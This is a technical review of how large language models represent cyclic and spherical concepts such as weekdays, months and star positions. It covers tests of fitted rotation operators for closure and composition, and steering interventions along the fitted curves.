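Spherical harmonics are smooth patterns of high and low values over a sphere, much like sine and cosine waves on a circle. They are sorted by degree, with 2ℓ + 1 patterns of degree ℓ. The three patterns of degree 1 are the three coordinates of a position on the sphere. Each rises steadily from one point to the opposite point, like height above the equator. The five patterns of degree 2 vary twice as fast. One of them is high at both poles and low around the equator.

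Rotating the sphere turns each pattern into a mixture of patterns of the same degree. Each degree therefore gives a linear representation of the rotation group, with 3×3 matrices for degree 1 and 5×5 matrices for degree 2. Storan and colleagues prove that if the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them, the principal components are spherical harmonics. When similarity fades smoothly with angle, the components should come in blocks of three, five, then seven, with equal eigenvalues inside each block. A closed ring gives pairs of equal eigenvalues, and an open row gives no equal eigenvalues, so neither could produce this sequence.

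They checked it on the activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich released. In Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, components 1 to 4 best matched degree 1, components 5 to 8 best matched degree 2, and the next components best matched degree 3. The first block has four components because one of them mainly separates stars from constellations. Within that block, the best three-dimensional subspace matched the true positions with a mean cosine of 0.92, compared with 0.12 when they shuffled the objects. For degree 2, the figures were 0.73 and 0.17.

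Five of the seven models showed roughly this order of degrees. Mixtral-8x22B was borderline, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed no clear order. Storan and colleagues conclude that the representation isn't a sphere, but the disagreement is partly about terminology. The degree-1 part is the sphere, and the higher degrees bend it, much as the second frequency bends the circle of months.

The symmetry is only moderate. In Mistral Large 2, the angle between two objects explained 49 per cent of the variation in the Gram matrix. The figure was between 40 and 58 per cent in the five models and 7 per cent in gpt-oss-120b.

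To see whether text could be the source, Storan and colleagues built word vectors from four old stargazing guides with 131,000 tokens in total. For 39 objects, the mean cosine with the true positions was 0.55 and the median 0.68, against a mean of 0.22 for shuffled positions. However, they had chosen these guides from 24 astronomy books because the guides' co-occurrence tables correlated with the cosines of the angles between objects. Those cosines form exactly the Gram matrix of the degree-1 patterns, so the selection favoured this result. Degree 2 is a fairer test, and the score there was only just above chance, at 0.39 against a shuffled mean of 0.27, with 95 per cent of shuffles below 0.35.

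They argue that the books score lower than the model because the books are short. In simulated counts with perfect rotational symmetry, a corpus the size of the books usually scored between 0.27 and 0.56. Reaching the model's 0.92 took 32 to 64 times as much text, or about 4 to 8 million tokens, which a large model could plausibly have been trained on.

### What closure means when the list is not closed

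Every T/I operation maps the set of 24 triads to itself, but rotations don't do this for the 188 objects in the sky. For example, a rotation that carries Sirius to the position of Vega moves nearly all the other objects to positions where the list has none. The rotation group acts on the whole sphere, and the 188 objects are a sample of points on it, so a test that required orbit closure on the list would fail at the first rotation.

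Closure can still hold for a surface of activations. Suppose a function f gives an activation for every point in the sky, including points with no named object. For each rotation R, there should be a matrix ρ(R) with f(Rp) = ρ(R)f(p), so that the matrix sends the activation for each point p to the activation for the rotated point Rp. A tester can check this only where a rotation brings one named object close to another, or by interpolating between named objects.

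If activations in some three-dimensional subspace are a linear image Bp of the positions p, with B invertible, then for every rotation R the matrix BRB⁻¹ maps Bp to BRp, and these matrices compose correctly. Testing their composition would therefore add nothing to the decoding result. The evidence is how well the linear map places objects left out of the fit, and whether B preserves angles, which the 49 per cent figure measures.

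The rotation that takes one star to another isn't unique either. After rotating the sky to carry Sirius to Vega, one can turn it about Vega by any angle and Vega stays where it is. The resulting rotations all send Sirius to Vega but send almost every other point to different places, so a pair of stars does not determine a group element the way a pair of months or chords does. The prompts don't specify one either, because "close to" is a symmetric relation with no direction or angle, unlike "three days later", and the experiments never ask a model to rotate anything.

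Symmetric statistics are therefore enough to explain the sky results, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the sphere does for the model. One of their checks suggests that the models don't mainly store positions there. When asked directly for coordinates and allowed to reason first, the models placed most stars and other non-constellation objects within 1°, far more precisely than the sphere does. Even gpt-oss-120b, whose activations barely contain the sphere, placed over 70 per cent of these objects within 1°.

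## Fitted operators: closure and composition on held-out cases

An operator for "one day later" makes predictions that a plot of the weekdays does not. When fitted to the six steps from Monday to Sunday, it predicts where the step after Sunday goes and where seven steps from any day lead. These predictions are useful only if they could have been wrong. An unrestricted matrix fits any order of the seven centroids exactly, so the tester has to choose the kind of operator, the number of dimensions and the held-out cases carefully.

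### Three operators for one step

Write xⱼ for the vector of concept j. From a list of pairs (xⱼ, xⱼ₊₁), a tester can fit three kinds of operator:

- **Translation:** T(x) = x + t. The best t is the average of the differences xⱼ₊₁ − xⱼ.
- **Rotation:** T(x) = R(x − a) + b, where a is the mean of the starting vectors and b is the mean of the targets. A method called orthogonal Procrustes finds R. It forms the matrix M = Σ(xⱼ₊₁ − b)(xⱼ − a)ᵀ, factors it as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, and takes R = UVᵀ. If the result is a reflection, changing the sign of the last column of U gives the best rotation.
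- **General linear map:** T(x) = Ax + c, which least squares finds.

In a plane, these operators have 2, 3 and 6 adjustable parameters, and six steps impose 12 equations, so all three can fail to fit. In 4,096 dimensions, the rotation can still fail because it has to preserve the distances between days.

### Seven points on a half-circle

Suppose seven concepts lie at 30° steps along a half-circle, from 0° to 180°. A 30° rotation about the circle's centre carries each of the first six concepts exactly to the next. It carries the last concept from 180° to 210°, which misses the first concept, at 0°, by 150°.

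The table compares this half-circle with a regular heptagon of the same radius. The tester fits each operator to the six inner steps, then applies it to the seventh. Errors are root-mean-square distances in units of the radius. "No movement" is the prediction that each concept stays where it is.

| Arrangement | Operator | Error on inner steps | Error on the wrap-around step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heptagon | No movement | 0.87 | 0.87 |
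| Heptagon | Translation | 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Heptagon | Rotation | 0 | 0 |
| Half-circle | No movement | 0.52 | 2.00 |
| Half-circle | Translation | 0.40 | 2.33 |
| Half-circle | Rotation | 0 | 1.93 |

In both arrangements, the best general linear map equals the rotation, so we can't use the inner steps to distinguish a closed ordering from an open one.

The same holds beyond half-circles, for any open ordering where similarity depends only on separation. The distances among the first six concepts match those among the last six, so by the Gram criterion, some distance-preserving map fits every inner step exactly.

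Including the wrap-around step in the fit hides the problem. The best single rotation for all seven steps of the half-circle, taken about the mean of the points, turns by 53.7°. Seven such turns make 376°, only 16° past a full turn, so the operator seems to close, and a tester who reported only closure would wrongly conclude that the half-circle is a cycle. But the rotation fits badly, with a typical error of 0.72 times the points' typical distance from their mean.

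The order of the points doesn't reveal the problem either. Before fitting a closed curve through the weekday centroids, Gupta and colleagues checked that the shortest round trip through them follows the calendar. That check detects a scrambled order, but points arranged in calendar order along the half-circle also pass it.

### Scoring an operator

**Closure** measures how far Tⁿ is from the identity. For a rotation of the plane by an angle θ, n steps move a point at distance 1 from the centre by 2|sin(nθ/2)|, which is 0 for a perfect cycle and at most 2. The half-circle scores 1.93. Small errors in the angle add up, so a weekday rotation of 50° instead of 51.4° is 10° short after seven steps. Closure also needs to be paired with an accuracy score, because an operator that moves nothing has zero closure error.

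**Composition consistency** compares TₐT_b with Tₐ₊b. The tester has to fit each operator separately, with T₂ fitted on pairs such as Monday and Wednesday and T₃ on pairs such as Monday and Thursday. If T₂ were defined as T₁ applied twice, T₁T₁ would equal T₂ by definition, and comparing them would test nothing.

Passing this test doesn't show that a family is closed. On the half-circle, T₂ is a turn of 60° and T₃ a turn of 90°, and together they give the 150° of T₅. Every composition that stays within the week works, because turning by 30° per step is a valid action of the integers. Compositions that pass the end of the week fail. Eight days later is the same weekday as one day later, so T₄ applied twice should equal T₁, but it turns by 240° and T₁ turns by 30°. Of the 36 ordered pairs of shifts from one to six days, 21 add up to seven or more days, and those 21 should be scored separately.

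**Eigenvalues** are the factors by which a matrix scales the directions it maps to themselves. For a rotation, they are complex numbers of size 1 whose angles are the angles of rotation. If Tⁿ is the identity, every eigenvalue of T must be an nth root of unity. For weekdays, n = 7, so the allowed angles are 0°, ±51.4°, ±102.9° and ±154.3°. Changes of coordinates don't affect eigenvalues, so a family on an ellipse passes this test even though no rotation fits it.

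However, an angle's closeness to some root of unity is weak evidence. A random angle is on average only 13° from the nearest seventh root and 7.5° from the nearest twelfth. The half-circle's 30° is exactly a twelfth root, so the tester must specify the cycle length and the expected root in advance.

**Held-out error** is the distance between T's prediction and the true vector for cases not used to fit T. Cosine similarities need to be compared with those of an operator that leaves every vector unchanged, because neighbouring months on a perfect circle already have a cosine of 0.87.

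### Giving the fit a chance to fail

In k dimensions, a general linear map with a free shift can fit any k + 1 pairs exactly, provided the starting points are in general position, so only additional pairs test the fit.

| Dimensions kept | Spare weekday steps (of 6) | Spare month steps (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

With six or more dimensions, the inner weekday steps don't determine where the fitted operator sends Sunday, because Sunday's vector has a component outside the span of the other six days' vectors. The result for the wrap-around step then depends on how the fitting software sets the operator's action on that component.

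The free shift also matters because, without it, a map that fits the inner steps of a centred family exactly must close, as shown earlier. With a shift c, the same calculation gives T(x₆) = x₀ + 7c, so the operator closes only if c is zero, that is, if its fixed point is the mean of the family. On the half-circle, the fixed point is the centre of the circle, 0.53 radii from the mean.

Noise also distorts a general linear map. If the tester pairs a Monday vector from one sentence with a Tuesday vector from another, scatter in the starting vectors makes least squares shrink the fitted matrix. When the scatter is equal in all directions, the matrix shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + s²), where s is the size of the scatter in radii. For the scatter of 0.65 that Gupta and colleagues found in web text, the factor is 0.70 per step, and seven steps shrink a vector to 8 per cent of its length. Subtracting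 each context's mean reduces the scatter to 0.23, so that a vector keeps 70 per cent of its length after seven steps. Averaging the vectors into centroids before fitting reduces the shrinkage further, and restricting the fit to rotations prevents it.

New prompts are the easiest cases to hold out, but they give the weakest test. New sentences about Monday give vectors close to the old ones, so a matrix that works as a lookup table also transfers to them, whatever order the days are put in. Holding out a concept is a harder test. The tester fits both the plane and the operator to the six days other than Thursday, then predicts Thursday from Wednesday. A rotation gives a definite prediction, but a lookup table can't because it has no entry for Thursday.

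An operator fitted at layer 10 can fail at layer 20 even if both layers have a perfect action, because later layers may represent the same family in different directions. A fairer test is to refit the operator at layer 20 and compare its eigenvalues with those from layer 10.

The same pipeline should also run on data where it ought to find nothing:

- *Shuffled orders.* For seven points on a perfect circle in random order, the best rotation still reaches a cosine of about 0.45 between predictions and targets when the tester fits all seven steps. For twelve points the figure is about 0.32.
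- *Open families.* Twelve consecutive letters should pass the inner steps if they form a smooth curve, and fail the wrap-around step.
- *Random points with the same covariance as the real family.* These keep the spread along each principal component but have no ordering. They show how much of the score comes from a few components holding most of the variance.

A further control checks whether an operator fitted to one shift predicts the results of other shifts nearly as well. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) took linear maps fitted to decode facts from a model's activations, such as the country of a capital city, and applied each map to the subjects of every other relation. The maps extracted coarse properties, such as "country of", that several relations share. An operator for "three months later" could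 likewise do little more than produce something month-like. If T₃ predicts the month two steps ahead nearly as well as the month three steps ahead, it hasn't captured the shift.

### Relations that undo themselves

Opposites and other paired words give the simplest closure test, which is whether applying an operator twice returns the original word. Reflections pass this test, unlike nonzero translations. *Reflection-based Word Attribute Transfer* compares reflections and translations on word2vec and GloVe vectors. Ishibashi and colleagues used 53 male–female pairs, 140 singular–plural pairs, 109 capital–country pairs and 1,934 antonym pairs, and held out part of each set for testing. They counted an answer as correct if the target was the nearest word in the whole vocabulary. The table gives the percentage correct with word2vec.

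| Operator | Male–female | Singular–plural | Capital–country | Antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mirror for all words | 20.8 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| A separate mirror for each input word | 41.7 | 22.0 | 58.0 | 28.8 |
| Translation, always in one direction | 25.0 | 2.0 | 32.0 | – |
| Translation, told which way to go | 62.5 | 4.0 | 64.0 | – |

The translation in the third row can be right for only one member of each pair, because the other requires the opposite translation. The operator in the fourth row doesn't have this limitation because its input includes a label for the member, such as whether the word is male or female. A reflection doesn't require that label, but a single reflection does no better overall than the translation in one fixed direction.

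A separate mirror for each word works much better than a single mirror. In GloVe it reaches 76 per cent for capitals and countries, against 44 per cent for the translation that is given the direction. But a small neural network computes the mirror from the input word, so "king" and "queen" can get different mirrors. Ishibashi and colleagues point out that applying the operator twice is then no longer guaranteed to return the original word, though they found that paired words tend to get similar mirrors. The operator may therefore not have order 2, whereas the single mirror certainly does but is inaccurate. A direct test would apply the operator twice and measure how far the result lies from the original word.

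The single mirror's result for antonyms shows why a closure test needs an accuracy score alongside it. The mirror got none of the antonyms right and left every word in a set of unrelated words in place. A mirror that hardly moves anything would produce both results, and it would still pass the closure test because it is an exact reflection.

RotatE, a 2019 method for databases of facts, represents each entity as a list of complex numbers and each relation as a list of angles. Applying a relation rotates each number by the corresponding angle. Applying two relations in succession adds their angles, and the inverse relation has the opposite angles. A relation of order 2 can only use angles of 0° and 180°, which flips the sign of some coordinates, and a relation of order 7 needs multiples of 51.4°. These rotations always commute, so they can't represent the transpositions and inversions of musical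 chords. RotatE also learns its vectors and angles together, so its success on a set of facts shows that vectors with this structure can exist. Fitting an operator to an already trained language model instead tests whether that model's vectors have the structure.

Negation is another operation of order 2. Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) studied it in *Dynamics Reveals Structure* using gradients instead of activations. The gradient of a statement's score is the direction to change the model's weights to make the statement more likely. The gradients for "q" and "not q" must be exact opposites, with a cosine of −1, if every small weight change that raises the score of "q" is to lower the score of "not q" by the same amount. In two Qwen3 models and one Olmo3 model, the cosine was about 0.85, so a small training step that makes a fact more likely will usually make its negation more likely too.

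This result rules out a complete sign reversal but not other operators of order 2. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.85, a reflection can swap them by reversing a component that accounts for only 7.5 per cent of each vector's squared length. As with antonyms, the test would be whether the same reflection works for many pairs.

Chang and colleagues also prove that combining statements is harder than negating them. They show that if the features of "p" and "q" consistently determine the feature of "p and q", the rule B(p, q) that combines them must be linear in each argument separately. This conflicts with negation. Let v be the feature of "p". Since "p and p" means the same as "p", B(v, v) = v. The negation of "p" has feature −v, so by the same reasoning B(−v, −v) = −v. But linearity in each argument makes the two minus signs cancel, so B(−v, −v) is also v, and v must be zero.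 The theorem concerns a guarantee that covers every possible small update to the weights, so a model could still combine statements correctly by nonlinear means.

### One rotation for many sentences

The closest published work to a fitted-operator test uses sentence embeddings, which are single vectors for whole sentences. In *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, Freenor and Alvarez (2025) studied three edits: negating a sentence, making it conditional and making it more polite. They generated 1,000 sentence pairs for each edit in each of seven languages, and also used two existing English datasets. They compared a single Procrustes rotation, a mean difference along the sphere on which the embeddings lie, and their own method, RISE, which rotates every original sentence's embedding to one reference point and then averages the displacements from there. They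 scored each method by the cosine between predicted and actual vectors on held-out pairs.

| Operator | English, grammatical changes | English, changes of meaning | Transfer between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Mean difference | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.72–0.91 |
| Procrustes rotation | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.25–0.62 |

The rotation outperforms the other methods on the easiest data but fails on the hardest. Freenor and Alvarez conclude that one rotation for all sentences is too rigid, but it is at least as likely that the rotation has too many adjustable parameters. In the largest of their three models, which has 3,072 dimensions, a rotation has 4.7 million, and 1,000 pairs leave its effect on most directions undetermined. Sentences in a new language could easily vary in those directions. Testing a rotation restricted to a few dimensions would show which explanation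 is right. The middle column is also uncertain, since the paper elsewhere reports only 0.62 to 0.74 for RISE on the same English dataset.

Freenor and Alvarez describe their operations as commutative, meaning that two edits give the same result in either order. They base this on a theorem that, for small edits, the results of the two orders differ by at most a constant multiple of the product of the edits' sizes. But any two small, smooth movements satisfy this bound, so it would hold even for meaningless edits. Their derivation also shows that, to first order, applying one edit after another adds the two displacements. Negating a sentence twice would therefore move it twice as far from the original as negating it once, instead of returning it to the original.

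### Homomorphism error

Two papers from 2026 treat composition in language explicitly as an approximate homomorphism. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, trained small transformers from scratch on commands such as "jump twice" and "look then walk". The models had to write out the actions, so "jump twice" becomes "jump jump". For a modifier m, such as "twice", and an expression e, the homomorphism error is the average of

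‖h(m(e)) − Tₘ(h(e))‖²,

where h is the activation at some layer and Tₘ is an operator fitted for that modifier. An and Du averaged the error over three kinds of operator: linear, bilinear and a small neural network. They also defined a version for connectors such as "then".

An and Du tested the models on commands with 5 to 12 actions, longer than any in training, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Inserting up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands raised the error for modifiers from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy fell from about 47 to 42 per cent. Across these noise levels, a curve fitted to the error explained 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy. In a second experiment, they trained the models to reduce the error by adding it to the training objective. Accuracy rose slightly, and the increase was statistically significant (p = 0.023).

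The definition of the target weakens this evidence. An and Du define the activation for "jump twice" as the average of the activations for "jump" and "twice". In the version they used for training, the operator receives both activations as input, so an operator that simply averaged them would have zero error in any network, even one that had learned nothing about "twice". Any remaining error may depend on how well the operator was trained or on the overall size of the activations. The second experiment compared these models with ones trained without the extra term, so it doesn't show that the correct pairing of modifiers and expressions caused the improvement. A control with scrambled modifiers would test that.

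The score measures whether one operator predicts one modified expression, so it also doesn't test composition in the sense of a group action. A group-like test would apply the operators for "twice" and "thrice" in both orders and check whether the results agree, since both orders give six repetitions.

Mohr, Dujany and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, apply a similar definition to noun phrases such as "red car" and "toy gun". An encoder f is ε-compositional for a type of modifier if some operator Φ satisfies

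‖f(modifier + noun) − Φ(f(modifier), f(noun))‖ ≤ ε

for every valid phrase of that type. Since Φ can be any function, a finite list of phrases always has a good one, and the proof in the paper constructs it as a lookup table. The definition becomes testable only with a restricted Φ and phrases that the tester held out.

Mohr and colleagues measured retrieval instead of ε. They counted how often the encoder ranked the right paraphrase first for 4,000 phrases, before and after further training on 3.3 million pairs of synonyms and definitions.

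| Type of modifier | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersective | red car | 33.2% | 40.3% |
| Subsective | large ant | 22.9% | 27.9% |
| Relational | electric car | 35.6% | 19.4% |
| Modal | alleged thief | 19.4% | 19.6% |
| Privative | toy gun | 6.5% | 7.0% |

Their theory predicts that distortion increases down the table. The scores after training roughly follow that order, but before training the relational phrases scored highest. The results come from one training run per condition, and a paraphrase can be hard to retrieve for reasons unrelated to composition, such as having many close competitors in the list. The results are compatible with different operators for different types of modifier, but they don't measure any operator.

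### The missing measurement

A limited literature search in October 2026 found no study that fits operators to a language model's activations and compares Tⁿ with the identity, or TₐT_b with Tₐ₊b. The prompts for such a study already exist. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager et al., 2026) uses addition questions about two closed families, weekdays (49 questions) and months (84), and two open ones, letters and ages. For the open families, it leaves out questions whose answer would run past the end, such as letters after Z.

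That study averages activations by the correct answer, so its centroid for Thursday mixes "three days after Monday" with "one day after Wednesday". A tester could instead compute one set of centroids from questions with offsets of one to four and another from questions with offsets of five to seven. The tester would then fit operators to the inner steps of the first set and test them on the wrap-around step in the second. The letters and ages would serve as controls, since they don't wrap around and should fail this test.

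## Causal tests that move a feature around its circle

An operator that accurately predicts unseen vectors may still have no effect on the model's answers, so researchers also intervene while the model is running. With the prompt "Two days from Monday is", they might change the activation at "Monday" so that the model treats the day as Thursday and answers "Saturday". Some ways of making this change would work just as well if the weekdays had no cyclic structure.

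### Three ways to turn Monday into Thursday

Let x be the activation at "Monday" in one prompt, c the centre of the weekday family, and v_d the centroid of day d.

- **Writing in the target** replaces x, or the part of it in some plane, with Thursday's position.
- **Adding a difference** changes x to x + (v_Thu − v_Mon).
- **Applying a fixed rotation** turns x about c by three sevenths of a circle within the plane of the weekdays, and leaves the rest of x alone.

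Writing in Thursday's vector as the target only requires the model to distinguish it from the other days' vectors. The experimenter does the calendar arithmetic and then looks up the answer's vector, so the same method would work for seven unrelated nouns.

Adding a difference keeps more of the original activation, but "three days later" is then a different vector for each starting day. These vectors also compose perfectly for any seven points, because the middle term cancels:

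(v_Thu − v_Mon) + (v_Sat − v_Thu) = v_Sat − v_Mon.

The seven steps around the week add up to zero for the same reason, so composition and closure provide no evidence of a group action when the experimenter adds differences.

A fixed rotation is the only one of these interventions that tests a group action directly. The same plane, centre and angle have to work for all seven starting days, and they don't specify where Thursday is. If the days were out of order or badly spaced, the rotation would send some of them to the wrong place.

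### Specifying the rotation

Let E be a matrix whose two columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the plane, and let R be a turn of 51.4°. The intervention for k days is

x ↦ x + E(Rᵏ − I)Eᵀ(x − c).

The experimenter should find the plane using neutral sentences that don't appear in the test. The rotation should be applied at the day's token in an early layer, before the model has copied the day to other positions.

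**The centre** needs more care, because the surrounding text shifts all seven days together. If the assumed centre is wrong by a distance δ, a turn by θ misplaces the result by 2δ sin(θ/2), which is almost 2δ for a turn of three days. With the scatter that Gupta and colleagues found in web text, using a single centre for all contexts would typically put the result more than a radius from its target, which is farther than the 0.90 radii between neighbouring days. The experimenter can avoid this by running each prompt with all seven days and using the mean of those seven activations as that prompt's centre.

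The experimenter should fix the angle in advance at exactly 360k/7 degrees for a shift of k days. They can use the step from Monday to Tuesday to decide which direction counts as "later", but must then keep that direction for every other day.

**Controls** should move the activation as far as the rotation does, since a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model. Rotating by one, two and three days moves a point by 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95 radii. One control moves the activation the same distance in a random direction outside the family. Another rotates it backwards by the same angle, which should produce the day k days earlier. A third adds the same vector to every day, such as the vector from Monday to Thursday. On a perfect circle, adding that vector to Thursday gives a point 2.9 radii from the centre that is still closest in direction to Thursday, whereas the rotation would give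 Sunday.

The rotation has to work for every starting day and every step. There are 42 combinations for weekdays, and 21 of them cross from Sunday to Monday. A high average could hide failures at the crossing, so the experimenter should report those 21 separately. The experimenter should also compare the results with the model's own answers. If a rotation turns Monday into Thursday, "Two days from Monday is" should get whatever answer the model normally gives to "Two days from Thursday is". In the experiments of Engels and colleagues, Mistral 7B got all seven questions of the form "Seven days from Monday is" wrong, so a comparison with the correct answers would mix the model's arithmetic errors with failures of the rotation.

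Two rotations at the same layer compose automatically, because their angles add. A more informative test would rotate the activation by two days at one layer and by three days at a later one, then check whether the model gives the same answer as it does after a single five-day rotation. The answers can differ if the model doesn't process the first rotated activation as it would the activation for a real day.

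### Writing a day onto the circle

Engels and colleagues originally found the circles with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. If a feature fills a plane, the dictionary is likely to contain many vectors in that plane, and these will have high cosine similarities. The researchers therefore grouped similar dictionary vectors, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the principal components of each reconstruction.

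This gave 1,000 groups for GPT-2, and they inspected about 500 by hand. It gave about 2,700 for Mistral 7B, and they inspected about 2,000. They also scored the GPT-2 groups on whether each shape could be split into one-dimensional parts. The days, months and years all ranked among the top 28 of the 1,000. The score doesn't separate closed orderings from open ones, since the years scored about as well as the two calendar cycles.

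The main intervention experiments used the arithmetic prompts and a plane found with labels:

1. Take the activations at the day's token and keep their first five principal components.
2. Fit a linear probe from those components to a unit circle, with day j at an angle of 360j/7 degrees.
3. Replace the activation with the average over all prompts, except in the probe's plane, where the target day's position goes in.

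This intervention writes in the target and keeps almost nothing of the original activation. Engels and colleagues made 294 such changes for weekdays and 1,584 for months in both Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured the effect by comparing the logits of the original answer and the new one. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities.

They compared the circle with three baselines: copying the whole activation from a prompt about the target day, copying only its five principal components, and using the average activation with no day written in. In early layers, writing in a position on the circle had almost the same effect as copying the whole activation. It usually did better than copying five components, but that comparison isn't entirely fair, because copying five components left in place the rest of the original activation, which could still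 indicate the old day. All these effects dropped at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the prompt.

Two coordinates are therefore enough to determine which day the model uses. It is less clear how much the circular order matters, because the probe was fitted with labels. If all five components carried information about the day, a probe trained on a shuffled order would still explain, on average, five sixths of the variation in the seven target positions. The real figure would be lower, because some of the components follow the offset instead of the day. A probe with shuffled labels would be a useful control.

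A second experiment has less of this problem. Engels and colleagues fitted the circle inside the plane that the autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral 7B. With two dimensions available, a shuffled order would explain only a third of the variation on average.

| Where the plane came from | Average logit difference at layer 8 | The same layer-8 probe at layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on five principal components | −2.58 | 0.029 |
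| Sparse autoencoder | −2.01 | −2.32 |

A negative difference means the new answer is more probable than the original, about 7 times as probable at −2.01 and about 13 times at −2.58. At its own layer, the autoencoder's plane was slightly less effective than the labelled probe, but it still worked two layers earlier, where the labelled probe had no effect. This suggests that the labelled probe had partly fitted details of one layer, and that the autoencoder's plane is closer to something the model uses throughout.

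The closest experiment to a rotation test is a sweep at layer 5 of Mistral 7B, in which Engels and colleagues inserted points at 100 angles and 21 distances from the centre and recorded the model's top answer for each. The answer depended mainly on the angle. If rotating any inserted point by 51.4°, a seventh of a turn, advanced the answer by one day, that would be evidence for an action of C₇ on the plane. But the results were published as a coloured map, without a score for each starting point and rotation step. The sweep also used idealized points with the rest of the activation averaged away, so it doesn't show that the same rotation works on activations the model produces.

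### Moving along a fitted curve

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* examines the points between the days. Wurgaft and colleagues worked at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of their addition questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. They fitted a smooth curve through the centroids of each family's answers, using closed curves for weekdays and months and open curves for letters and ages.

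To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they replaced the activation with 50 points in turn, either along the curve or along the straight line between the two centroids. The probability moved from each day to the next along the curve, but often jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight line. They then measured how far the model's output probabilities were from those it produces without intervention, and summed the distances over the path.

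| Family | Ordering | Total distance, curve | Total distance, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | closed | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | closed | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | open | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | open | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve improves on steering along a straight line by a factor of 2.6 to 3.0 in all four families. Letters and ages benefit about as much as weekdays and months, so the improvement doesn't distinguish cyclic families from non-cyclic ones. Part of the advantage may also come from the method, because steering along the curve changed only 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation.

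Distances show a similar pattern. The length along the activation curve between two concepts correlated with the corresponding length in output space at 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months, but at 0.999 for both open families. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, choosing a smooth sequence of output probabilities and searching for activations that would produce it. For weekdays, the activations they found matched the original curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For letters, the figures were 0.78 and 0.23. These results are stronger evidence than a plot that a family's shape is connected to the model's answers, but the connection holds for any smooth ordering.

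In one of two further experiments that bear on closure, the model received long random walks over arbitrary words arranged on a 9 × 9 cylinder, which wraps around in only one direction. Distances in activation space and output space had a correlation of 0.99. The words had no such order in the training text, so a network can pick up a cyclic arrangement from the prompt alone.

The other experiment used a small video model trained on a car in a valley. The car's position runs from a wall at one end to a goal at the other and doesn't wrap around. The curve of activations still closed, because the model gave similar vectors to the visually distinctive scenes at the two ends. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly. So a family of features can form a closed curve and respond well to steering even when no operation leads from the last position back to the first.

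### Where in the network the move works

Writing an answer into the activations at layer 28 gives little evidence about how the model represents the starting day. *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) compares the two places, using questions about months, weekdays and clock hours in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

The main intervention adds the difference between two centroids. When applied at the token for the starting month, it had its main effect in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. When applied at the last token, with centroids grouped by the model's predicted answer, it worked mainly in the last third. Changing the token for the interval, such as "four" in "four months", also worked only in the earlier layers. Weekdays and hours showed the same division between earlier and later layers.

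Gupta and colleagues found a similar division on weekday questions in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering at the day's token gave the intended answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. Steering at the answer position failed until layer 18 and succeeded 83 per cent of the time by layer 31. A rotation meant to change the starting day therefore has to be applied before roughly the middle of the network. Later rotations test the answer's geometry instead.

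Haim and McNamee also tried an "angular intervention", which gives an activation the direction of the target's centroid and keeps its original length. This is another way of writing in the target, not a rotation round the circle, because the directions are measured from the origin of the whole activation space rather than the centre of the family, and each target needs its own direction. The intervention worked in the late layers when applied at the last token, but had almost no effect in any layer when applied at the starting month.

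That last result is hard to reconcile with the early-layer effects that Engels and colleagues found, since both interventions replace nearly everything in the activation with averages. The studies used different versions of Llama and Mistral and centred the vectors differently, and either difference could matter. Haim and McNamee didn't test a rotation about the family's own centre, so the failure isn't evidence against one.

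### Seven states or a continuous ring?

Even if rotating by a seventh of a turn worked for every day, it would not show which group is acting. The seven shifts of the week form C₇, but a circle can also be rotated by other angles, such as 10° or 25.7°. If all rotations of the circle act on the model's weekdays, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also represent something in the model.

Gupta and colleagues looked for such a meaning, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted a closed curve through the seven centroids and moved the activation at the day's token along it by adding the difference between the target point on the curve and the centroid of the day in the prompt. Most of their prompts were ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." At the end of these sentences, day names account for only about 2 per cent of the next-token probability, compared with 74 per cent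 for the arithmetic questions, so the task doesn't require the model to predict a particular day.

Moving the activation at layer 2 in equal steps changed the model's output in jumps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. Moving it along the curve at layer 28 changed the output much more smoothly. After an early move, the unevenness grew from layer to layer, which suggests that the model's own processing pulls intermediate points towards one day or the other.

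To measure this locally, they computed a Jacobian, the table of how strongly each entry of the layer-28 activation responds to a small change in each entry at layer 2. The square root of the sum of its squared entries measures the sensitivity to changes in all directions together. Over a grid of 56 angles and 17 distances from the centre, this sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inward and outward from the ring like spokes.

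The table gives the sensitivity midway between days divided by the sensitivity at the days, so 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
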